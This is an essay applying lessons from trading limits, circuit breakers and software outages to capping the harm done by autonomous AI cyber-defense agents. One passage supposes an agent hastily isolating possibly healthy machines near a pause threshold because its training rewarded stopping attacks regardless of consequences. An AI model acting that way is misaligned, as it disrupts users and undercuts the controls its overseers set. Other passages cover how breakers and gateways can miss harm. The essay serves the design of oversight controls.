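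A threshold may stop being suitable when conditions change. Citigroup suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the trigger from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the 2022 incident, during which it suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that the 5% trigger would have suspended more, and Citigroup restored it four days after the incident. A company that raises its agent's cap during a severe attack could avoid the same mistake by having the increase expire automatically after a day or two.

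A system should block an action when information is missing, as FIA recommends for orders without a size limit. Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets, but its order system accepted a basket whose total value it couldn't calculate.

Finally, firms need to test the controls together. The PRA criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order from the trader's screen to the exchange. Each system could pass its own test while a mistaken basket went through all of them. To test a defense agent from end to end, a company could give it a detection rule that matches every machine on a copy of the network, let it run, and count how many machines go offline.

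## Whether trading halts calmed markets

A firm's own limits can stop its typing errors and runaway programs, but a market can also collapse without any obvious mistake, as the US market did in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, reported in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that they had no evidence that a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism had set off the crash, though they couldn't completely rule these out.

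### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. the fall accelerated, and prices dropped more than 5% further within minutes. Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that tracks an index of 500 large US companies. One trader, hedging against losses elsewhere, sold steadily from about 2:32 to 2:51 and accounted for 9% of trading in that time. The same trader had made hedges of similar size before, so the size of the sale doesn't explain the crash by itself. Some of the most active traders partly withdrew at about 2:45, which left even fewer buyers.

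At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell at whatever price is available once the market falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level of the next stop-loss order. The control checks whether the latest trade would set off a chain of such sales that moves the price outside a fixed range, which at the time was 6 index points either way for the E-mini. If it would, the control pauses trading before the chain can run. *The Flash Crash*, an academic study of high-frequency trading that day, reports that traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none. When trading resumed, the price recovered.

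CME Group, which owns the exchange, credited the pause with helping the recovery. It testified that futures and share prices had fallen almost in step until the pause, after which futures stopped falling but shares, which had no such control, kept dropping. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because traders in both markets had the same news. But CME was praising its own mechanism, and the futures price might have been close to its lowest point anyway.

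The stock market recovered more slowly and less smoothly. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but others fell much further, some to one cent. Market makers, the firms that must continually offer to buy and sell, sometimes meet that obligation with placeholder offers at absurd prices. Once the other buyers had gone, sellers traded at those prices. Of the securities that fell 60% or more, about 70% were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share.

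The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its stocks while other exchanges kept trading them at full speed. Some people told regulators that this made the fall worse, because sellers sent their orders to exchanges where fewer buyers were waiting. Others thought the slowdown had gathered buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The CFTC and SEC staff did not settle the dispute in their preliminary report. If the critics were right, a partial halt can move selling elsewhere without reducing it. A company with several defense agents would have a similar problem if it paused only one of them.

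### Price bands for single stocks

After the crash, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks and later replaced them with a system called limit up-limit down. It sets a price band around each stock's recent average price and blocks trades outside it.

Suppose a large company's stock has traded at an average of $40 over the past five minutes. That average is the reference price. For most of the day, the band for a stock like this is 5% on each side:

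- **Lower band:** $40 × (1 − 0.05) = $38
- **Upper band:** $40 × (1 + 0.05) = $42

If a burst of selling pushes the lowest offer down to $38, the stock can still trade at that price but not below it. If the offers at $38 remain after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then restarts it with an auction.

The band limits how fast a stock can fall but not how far, because the reference price moves. A stock that lost 1% every five minutes would fall by about a fifth in under two hours without touching the lower band, since the average would follow it down. A cap on a defense agent's actions per minute likewise doesn't limit the total number of actions it takes.

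### Halts for the whole market

The market-wide circuit breaker measures falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close, so the reference stays fixed all day. A fall of 7% or 13% halts all US stock trading for 15 minutes, but each halt can happen only once a day and can't start after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

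Exchanges arrived at these numbers largely by trial and error. The history appears in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the US exchanges, the brokerage regulator FINRA and advisers from large trading and investment firms. In 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in a day, exchanges agreed to halt trading when it dropped 250 points (12% at the time) and again at 400 points (19%).

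The exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points by October 27, 1997, when the breaker triggered for the first time. But the market had risen too, so 350 points was a fall of only 4.54%, and the Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. Prices then fell to the second threshold by 3:30, which closed the market for the day. The industry concluded that the thresholds were too low, and that their proximity and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

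Exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and set the first threshold at 10%. In the 2010 Flash Crash the Dow fell only about 9%, so trading continued. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. The current thresholds, agreed in 2012, fall between those that proved too tight in 1997 and those that proved too loose in 2010.

### More than a thousand halts in one day

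Both systems were in place on Monday, August 24, 2015. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the main findings of an SEC staff study, reports that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. Five minutes later it was above its opening price.

Exchanges halted individual securities 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds, accounted for 1,058 of the halts. These halts affected 327 products, an average of more than three halts each, while about 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

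Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading one against the other. That morning, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many of the stocks these funds held. Without current prices for the holdings, market makers had trouble judging what the funds were worth, and fund prices dropped rapidly. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks also swung sharply, even though those stocks had all opened on time.

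A trading halt should give buyers time to arrive, but it can't make them trade. Eric Noll, head of the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading, which led to further halts, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. Orders were already scarce in the opening minutes, when the number of shares on offer near the best price was more than 70% below normal for the largest stocks and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products.

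The market-wide breaker never triggered because it relied on the official index, which understated the decline. The index fell only 5.2%, while the stocks in it were down about 8% at current prices. The index used each stock's price on its main exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in just 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. It isn't clear that a halt would have helped, since the market recovered within minutes without one.

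A circuit breaker on a network could fail in the same way. Suppose it pauses the defense agent when too many services stop working, and it relies on reports from software on the machine running each service. Once the agent isolates a machine, the reports from that machine stop. If the breaker keeps using the last report, it will still count the service as working.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

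China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A 5% fall in an index of 300 major stocks would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

According to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), the index fell 5% on January 4, the first trading day under the new rule, and trading stopped. After trading resumed, the index took seven minutes to fall to the 7% threshold. On January 7 it fell through both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that day.

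China's thresholds were too close to ordinary price movements and too close to each other. In an interview with Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Hui Chen argues that China should have chosen a wider range than the United States because its share prices normally move more. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt also had good reason to hurry.

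In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both days and found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. Individual investors dominate Chinese share trading, so the result may not apply fully to markets where large institutions do most of the trading.

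### Four halts in March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within two weeks, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The table gives falls from the previous day's close:

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
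| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts were meant to keep the market orderly, so they could succeed even though the index went lower after each one. Investors had plenty of reasons to think companies were worth less. The MWCB Working Group therefore looked mainly at how trading went after each halt. All the S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end, and quoted prices soon became steadier. After three of the four halts, more stocks hit the upper price band than the lower one, because prices at first bounced back. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

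The report's own data support a weaker conclusion. Its closing summary says that volatility settled at levels similar to January 2020, before the crisis, but the detailed analysis says this only of exchange-traded products and puts overall volatility close to that of the surrounding crisis weeks. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening. The SEC staff's study of August 2015 found that the first 15 minutes of the day are normally the most volatile, so trading would probably have calmed somewhat after 9:50 even without a halt. The March 18 halt is a better test because it came in the middle of the day. The index fell further when trading resumed, then rallied before the close.

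Studies of trading data have produced mixed but mostly favorable results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences. Volatility and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped stabilize the market.

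The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, reached a similar conclusion in a paper it announced as *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective*. Investment Executive reports that, on average, returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after the halts, although spreads widened. Both the association and the working group represent organizations that run these halts. Chen, who doesn't represent such organizations, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without a halt.

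The halts took effect on time almost everywhere, stopping trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 series of options. But the exchange that lists the E-mini didn't receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff listened to a conference call and stopped futures trading manually about a minute later, after roughly 4,400 more contracts had traded. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades that reached the central record after the halts began. A minute's delay could matter much more on a network. The defense agent in the earlier example isolates 100 machines a second, so it could isolate 6,000 in that time.

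### Why a nearby threshold might speed up selling

A circuit breaker can cause some of the selling it is supposed to interrupt. If traders expect a halt at a 7% decline and the market is down 6%, those who need to sell may do so immediately, which pushes the market closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made an early version of the argument in 1994. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, investors who fear a halt and have to trade for reasons of their own will trade earlier, when fewer others are ready to trade with them. Suppose a pension fund has to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day to pay its members, and plans to sell them gradually over the afternoon. If a halt seems close, it sells them all at once, and the price falls further than it would have with gradual sales.

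Chen and colleagues show that the effect can occur even in a market with no hidden information and no shortage of trading partners. Their model has two investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimist borrows money to hold more of the stock. The market closes when the stock's price drops below (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the price at the start of the day and α is the permitted fall as a fraction of that price. In the basic model it stays closed until the end of the day.

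The optimist's borrowing is manageable while the market is open, because they can sell if bad news arrives. Once the market closes, they can't sell and might not be able to repay the loan. So the optimist has to sell all the stock bought with the loan before trading stops. The only buyer is the pessimist, who will buy more only at a lower price.

Some invented numbers make the size of the effect easier to see. Say the optimist thinks the stock is worth $100, the pessimist thinks it is worth $90, and the optimist has 80% of the wealth. Without a breaker, the price is the average of the two values weighted by wealth:

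0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $90 = $98

When the market is about to close, the price has to match only the pessimist's value, $90. The optimist expects this and starts selling earlier, so the price begins to fall before it reaches the threshold.

The effect is larger when pessimists hold less of the wealth. If they held only 5%, the price without a breaker would be $99.50, and the threat of closure would lower it by $9.50 instead of $8.

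In the model, a tighter threshold makes very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices less common, but it makes medium-sized gaps more common and increases volatility within the day. Regulators who choose a threshold based on how often the market fell 5% before there was a breaker will underestimate how often it will fall 5% afterward, and may set the threshold too tight.

### Evidence for and against a magnet

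*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper, adds a test of these predictions. According to Vereckey, the researchers used data on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and further sharp falls became more likely. The rise in volatility accelerated close to the threshold.

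A magnet effect would produce this pattern. But the market is usually close to a threshold only when the news is terrible, and terrible news raises volatility by itself. These halts almost never happen, so researchers have few chances to separate the two causes.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that reached their daily price ceilings, the highest price the rules allowed, during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the market-wide circuit-breaker threshold. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites a study of the Tehran exchange that found institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did. If that holds elsewhere, panic among inexperienced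 investors doesn't fully explain the effect.

The main evidence against this is the MWCB Working Group's finding that the 7% and 13% thresholds did not pull prices toward them in March 2020. The index fell at most 6.07% on March 11, short of the 7% threshold, and at most 12.18% on March 16, short of 13%. After each halt, the index kept falling past 7%, which the group took as a sign that prices were heading for a level unrelated to the threshold.

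These are weak arguments. Between the introduction of limit up-limit down and the review, the S&P 500 fell 6% on only five days, and on four of them it went on to fall 7%. A magnet effect could produce that record as easily as bad news could. The index's movements after a halt are also weak evidence of why it reached the threshold. On March 16, it crossed 7% in the first second of trading, too fast for anyone in the stock market to see the threshold approaching and react.

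The theory and the US evidence may be compatible. The basic model describes a closure that lasts all day, like the one at China's second threshold, and being unable to sell for 15 minutes is a much smaller risk. The US threshold that ends the trading day is 20%, and the market has never reached it. The working group had too little data to draw a conclusion about a magnet effect there. A magnet effect seems likely when the threshold is tight and the closure is long, but unproven for the short US halts.

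Traders rush to sell before a halt because they are afraid of being stuck with their shares. A defense agent has no shares to sell, and a fixed playbook would run the same way however close the threshold was. But an agent that can see how close it is to the threshold might rush to isolate machines that may not be compromised, especially if its training rewarded stopping attacks regardless of the consequences. There is no direct evidence of this, but a company could check for it by comparing the agent's decisions near the threshold with those far from it. An intruder who deliberately pushes the agent toward the threshold would be a separate problem.

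Chen also recommends that a breaker respond to direct signs of disorderly trading, because a panic and a reasonable response to bad news can look the same from the price level alone. On a network, a sudden rise in isolations could likewise mean a faulty rule or a real worm, and a breaker that only counts isolations would pause the agent in both cases. A better trigger would be a sign that the agent has gone wrong, such as isolating machines on which no other sensor has found a problem.

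### What a pause would supply on a network

According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988 with the stated purpose of giving people more information and a better chance to assess it. A network pause could serve the same purpose fairly well, since 15 minutes may be enough for an analyst to notice that a new detection rule matches healthy machines.

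A pause also gives people a chance to use their judgment. In a market, thousands of traders reconsider their orders, and the halt can end on schedule even if any one of them isn't paying attention, but on a network the decision probably falls to one or two analysts. If nobody is on duty, an agent that restarts automatically will go back to the same faulty rule.

A market can recover once selling pauses because lower prices attract buyers, but cyber defense has no real equivalent that brings a wrongly isolated server back online. This makes the most encouraging example, the five-second pause of 2010, a weaker precedent for cyber defense. Five seconds is too short for people to learn much or think anything over, so if the pause ended the fall in futures, it probably did so because new orders arrived, many of them from other programs.

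The ability to interrupt a chain of automatic reactions does carry over to cyber defense. The 2010 trading pause stopped stop-loss orders from setting one another off. If two defense agents kept isolating systems in response to each other, pausing them would also end the loop, even if nobody yet understood it.

Since October 2020, futures on the main US share indexes have resumed trading five minutes before the shares after a halt, so that stock traders have a current price to work from when the market reopens. A company could likewise restart its agent in one office and check the first few isolations before letting it act elsewhere.

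## Whether the harm of a defensive action can be measured in advance

A trading gateway can value an order immediately by multiplying the number of shares by a recent price. Isolating a server has no market price, so a cap on the harm it causes needs some other unit.

The trading figure is cruder than it looks, because it measures how much a firm has at stake, not how much it will lose. Knight Capital's loss was only about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A dollar limit also treats a million dollars of government bonds the same as a million dollars of a small, volatile stock unless someone adjusts it. Even so, a dollar limit would have been accurate enough to stop Knight early, so a unit for defensive actions can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful, as long as it isn't wrong by a factor of a thousand.

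### Five possible units

| Unit | What the gateway must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hosts | Which machines are already isolated | Treats a login server like a laptop |
| Value-weighted assets | A weight for each machine | Someone has to guess the weights and keep them current |
| Share of a service's capacity | How many of the service's machines are running | Ignores other services that rely on this one |
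| Users affected | Who needs each machine, directly or indirectly | Depends on a complete map of the network |
| Expected downtime | How long a repair will take | Often unknown until staff try |

The gateway needs more data to measure harm in units that are closer to what people lose. Users multiplied by hours of downtime is probably the closest unit, but the number of users affected and the length of the downtime are the hardest quantities to estimate.

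Share of capacity is a reasonable compromise for groups of identical machines. Suppose a shop runs ten web servers and needs six for its afternoon traffic. Isolating four doesn't harm customers, but isolating a fifth slows the site for everyone. At night the shop might manage with three. The gateway can easily count the running servers, but it also needs a measure of current traffic to work out how many the shop can spare.

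### One identity server and 500 laptops

Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, who log in to everything through one identity server. In this diagram, each arrow points from a machine to whatever stops working without it:

```
identity server ---> email         (3,000 staff)
                ---> file server   (1,200 staff)
                ---> order system  (400 staff)

each laptop     ---> its one user
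```

To estimate the harm of isolating a machine, the gateway could follow the arrows:

1. Mark the machine as offline.
2. Mark as offline any service that needs it and has no working substitute.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.
4. Count everyone who uses an offline machine or service, each person once.

For the identity server, the answer is 3,000 people, because the users of the file server and the order system also use email. For 500 laptops it is 500. If either isolation lasts two hours, the units compare like this:

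| Unit | 500 laptops | 1 identity server |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 500 | 1 |
| Weighted points (laptop 1, critical server 100) | 500 | 100 |
| Share of login capacity | 0% | 100% |
| Users affected | 500 | 3,000 |
| User-hours lost | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Even the weights from the earlier 10,000-host example rank the two actions in the wrong order. The identity server would need a weight of 3,000 to match the user count.

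A second identity server makes fixed weights even harder to choose. If either server can handle every login alone, isolating one harms nobody, but isolating both harms all 3,000 people. The harm of isolating a server depends on what else is offline, so the gateway has to repeat the count for every request. Stock positions differ because their combined value is the sum of their individual values, whichever the firm bought first.

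The harm also depends on how long the action lasts. People who have already logged in can often keep working until their session expires, so isolating the identity server for ten minutes might inconvenience only a few of them, while isolating it all day would stop nearly everyone from working.

### Outages that began with protective or automated software

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. But the outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut off access to healthcare and banking (Insurance Journal, 2024). Microsoft explained that the effects were so broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. A cap of 2% of hosts, applied to all the world's Windows machines,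 would have allowed the whole outage.

McAfee's antivirus failure in 2010 was closer to a wrongful containment. On April 21 the company sent out new detection rules that misidentified svchost.exe, an ordinary part of Windows, as a virus. According to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, the antivirus software quarantined the file on computers running one version of Windows XP, and the machines shut down. McAfee said that 0.5% of its corporate customers had problems. eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* reports that they included police forces, hospitals and universities.

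The McAfee case also shows why downtime is hard to predict. Many companies distributed new rules from a central management tool, which seems to have spread the bad ones faster. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that the same tool couldn't reverse the damage, because the affected computers lost their network connection. Anyone estimating the downtime beforehand would probably have assumed that staff could send out a correction in minutes.

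Amazon's outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 started in a program that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that several copies of this program apply lists of addresses called plans. One copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in place. It then ran so slowly that another copy applied a newer plan, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. Another copy was deleting old plans at the time, so it deleted the one now in use, and with it every address for the database in Northern Virginia. A defense gateway could fail in the same way if it approved an isolation and the agent carried it out several minutes later, when the conditions the gateway had checked might have changed.

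Later that morning, other automation began removing healthy machines from service. New servers had started work before receiving their network settings, so they failed health checks even when nothing was wrong with them. In response, the system removed capacity from some load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. and turned off the automatic removals at 9:36. AWS plans to add a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This action limit is measured as a share of capacity and doesn't require AWS to put a value on any customer's service.

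None of the three failures involved an AI agent. A software update caused CrowdStrike's. McAfee's antivirus took a defensive action automatically, but it followed a fixed detection rule. Amazon's automation also worked without human approval, but it was managing capacity, not responding to an attack. All three are evidence about automatic action at scale, but not about how often a defense agent would make such mistakes.

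### Missing dependencies and stale records

The same outage exposed a dependency that someone mapping these systems could easily have missed. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries with one common type of login, even in regions far from the fault. Redshift was looking up their user groups through a system in Northern Virginia, and AWS describes this as a defect.

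Some of the harm also came late. While AWS could not start new servers, login credentials expired on some Redshift machines and automation tried to replace them. AWS had restored the database's addresses by 2:25 a.m. on October 20, but did not finish repairing these Redshift systems until 4:05 a.m. the next day. An estimate of how long the harm would last, based on the length of the original fault, would have been too low by more than a day.

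A missing arrow on a dependency map always makes an action look less harmful than it is. If nobody had recorded what relies on the identity server in the example, the four-step count would be zero users, and the gateway would treat the server as the safest machine in the company to isolate.

A company can find many of the dependencies between its machines by recording which ones communicate. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas et al., 2018), the report of a NATO workshop, lists such traffic records among the data a defense agent could use. But a backup system that runs only in emergencies may never appear in these records, and two machines can exchange a lot of traffic without either needing the other.

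Lists of machines also go out of date, sometimes within minutes. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defense agents on a network of 37 virtual machines. When an agent ordered a machine disabled, the software removed that machine from the agent's database. Sometimes the machine then sent another alert, because reports had arrived late or the command had got lost. The attacker's starting machine had no monitoring software, so the defenders could not see or disconnect it.

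The gateway described earlier would reject a request for a machine missing from the list, but it can't detect an outdated weight.

### The prices that researchers have chosen

Designers of simulated networks have to set a penalty for defensive actions, or the agent would shut everything down. In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems defended their own software and attacked each other's. Each service's score was a product of factors including availability and security, so an offline service earned nothing however secure it was. The security factor was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if one did. Installing a repair took the service offline for a round.

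Excluding points for attacking rivals, an unrepaired service that rivals broke into every round earned 1 point a round. A successfully repaired service earned nothing in the round when it was offline and 2 points in each later round, so it was level after two rounds and ahead after three. But if no rival had found the flaw, the repair lost 2 points and gained nothing. A correct containment and an unnecessary one differ in much the same way.

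The CAGE challenges add up penalties instead. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give the price list for the second challenge. At each step the defender loses:

- 0.1 points for each ordinary host that the attacker controls, after the first;
- 1 point for each server that the attacker controls;
- 1 point for restoring a machine to its original state, which interrupts its service for one step;
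- 10 points if the attacker disrupts a machine's service.

Under these penalties, ten restores count as much as one successful disruption. Restoring a laptop also carries the same penalty as restoring the most important server on the network, so the penalties don't reflect blast radius.

The fourth challenge comes closer to counting affected users. It simulates people at work, and the defenders lose points when those people can't use the network's resources (*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, 2025). Restoring a machine takes five steps instead of one, according to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025).

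But the fourth challenge also deducts a flat one point per restore, which its published reward tables leave out. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that this deduction made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders researchers usually compare against. It also accounted for 40.3 of the 50.89 points separating KEEP from the other, H-MARL Expert. Most of the gap therefore came from how often the two defenders restored machines, and many people comparing them may not have known about the deduction.

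Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), of the Alan Turing Institute, object more generally in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that detailed lists of penalties set up "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between network states and actions. They trained some agents on the second challenge's standard penalties and others on a single reward for keeping the attacker confined to the least important part of the network. The second group used restores more sparingly, even though restores carried no penalty for them. Attackers gained high-level access to important operational machines 0.33 times per episode against the second group and 8.12 times against the first.

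The simpler reward did worse on one measure, with attackers disrupting the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. The standard reward's 10-point penalty may be arbitrary, but it seems to have led agents to protect the most important machine.

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) adds a separate penalty for unnecessary disruption, such as isolating a host that the attacker never reached. This is close to what a company would want to measure. A simulator can apply the penalty because it keeps a record of which hosts the attacker controls. A real gateway has no such record when the request arrives, because the agent is still trying to work out whether the host is compromised.

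### When the defense does more damage than the attack

Nyberg and colleagues combine a machine's value and its downtime into one score. The people who designed their network's functions rated how much the availability of each machine mattered, from 1 to 5. The penalty for shutting a machine down is its full rating at every time step, and the penalty for isolating it is half that. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the software used to train the agents, explains that the penalty for isolation is lower because people can still use an isolated machine from within its own part of the network. Isolating a machine rated 4 for ten steps therefore carries a penalty of 20 points. A gateway could calculate this before acting if it knew how long the isolation would last.

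In one set of tests, simulated staff did their normal work while an automated attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server. The average costs were:

| Defender | Damage from the attack | Disruption from the defense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Experienced people | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Best learned agent | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Fixed rules | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |

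The fixed rules were the most effective of these at stopping the attack but had the worst total, because they reacted to every alert, including false alarms from ordinary work. The best learned agent prevented 1,228 points of damage but lost 4,157 points in doing so. The figure for human defenders is rough because only three people took part in this version.

The ranking depends on the scoring weights. Damage from the attack would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the learned agent to do better than no defender. Against another attacker, which explored the network more widely, the same agent lost 8,597 points, compared with 10,875 with no defender and 2,875 for the two people who faced that attacker.

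The formula also adds up machines separately without counting what depends on them, a flaw that isn't visible in these totals. On a 1-to-5 scale, no machine can count for more than five times as much as any other, so isolating an identity server can never score as more harmful than isolating five laptops.

### What constraints cost in defensive performance

An older experiment suggests that constraints can help a defender. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) combined a learning agent with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If the agent chose an action that would break a condition, the action was not carried out, and the agent received a penalty and chose again. On simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices, agents with the solver scored 17% to 70% higher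 than agents without it, presumably because they wasted less time on useless actions.

However, the solver checked conditions that were easy to calculate, such as whether the network had enough energy to run its attack detectors. Dutta and colleagues had to leave the loss from wiping healthy devices to a second check after the action, because in their simulation the agent could be certain that a device was compromised only after wiping it. Their result is good evidence for checking conditions that can be calculated before an action, but it provides little evidence about caps on harm.

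A 2026 experiment limited disruption directly and had a much worse result. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, gave defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge three budgets per episode: 50 restores, 10 restores without any visible sign of an attack, and 20 firewall changes. The results for restores were:

| Defender | Restores per episode | Episodes over the restore budget | Average score |
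|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without budgets | 355.4 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Trained with budgets | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |

The constrained defender almost always stayed within its restore budget, but it scored slightly worse than a defender that did nothing. A defender that acted at random also scored better than the constrained one, at −5,149.

The budget of 50 may not be to blame, because the constrained defender used less than a third of it. During training, Silva's software put a price on restores and adjusted it after each batch of episodes:

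new price = old price + 0.01 × (restores per episode − 50), but never below zero

A defender that makes 355.4 restores raises the penalty for a restore by about 3.05, while one that makes 15.5 lowers it by only about 0.35. Early overuse could therefore have left the penalty so high that the agent avoided even useful restores. A gateway that refused the 51st restore would not discourage the first 50 in this way.

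The figures from Rice and colleagues also suggest that a good defender can do well with fewer than 50 restores. At one point per restore, KEEP's penalty implies a little under 80 restores per episode. H-MARL Expert's penalty was about 40 points lower, which implies just under 40 restores, and it scored about −131 in their tests. Silva's defender scored far worse even without a cap on restores, though the experiments differ in their details. A cap would probably lower a skilled defender's score much less than it lowered Silva's.

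Priorities may also change during an attack, and retraining an agent to match takes time. Mujtaba and colleagues avoid this by combining a trained agent's preferences with a separate score for what staff currently want to protect:

final preference = (1 − α) × trained preference + α × protection score

Staff can raise α from 0 toward 1 to give their own priorities more weight. The method worked on simulated networks of 16 to 61 hosts, but agents trained with those priorities built into their rewards failed on the larger ones. The method changes what the agent prefers to do but doesn't guarantee that disruption will stay below a set limit.

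### Where a rough unit is good enough

The number of machines isolated is a good measure of harm for laptops and desktops. Most have one user and nothing else depends on them, so a cap of 200 isolated laptops means that at most roughly 200 people can't work normally. Some of those people do more urgent work than others, but the count is unlikely to misstate the harm by a factor of ten. An organization where laptops run shared equipment, such as a hospital, would have to list those machines separately.

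For a group of identical servers, share of capacity is probably the best measure. The company can set the cap based on traffic in its busiest hour, which makes the cap stricter than necessary at night but removes the need to measure traffic before every action.

A company doesn't need a precise measure of harm for the handful of servers that nearly everything relies on, because it can require human approval to isolate any of them, as SecODD's asset classes would. The difficulty is making sure the list of these servers is complete. Staff could look for missing entries by disconnecting servers one at a time during a planned quiet hour and seeing what stops working.

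Ordinary servers with partly known dependencies are the hardest group, and no advance measure of harm is reliable for them. A company could let the agent isolate one server, wait a few minutes to see whether users complain or services fail, and only then allow another. The gateway would then measure harm as it happened. This would limit the damage from a faulty detection rule, but it would be slow against a worm and would miss delayed harm like the expired credentials at Amazon.

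## What happens when a defense agent is stopped

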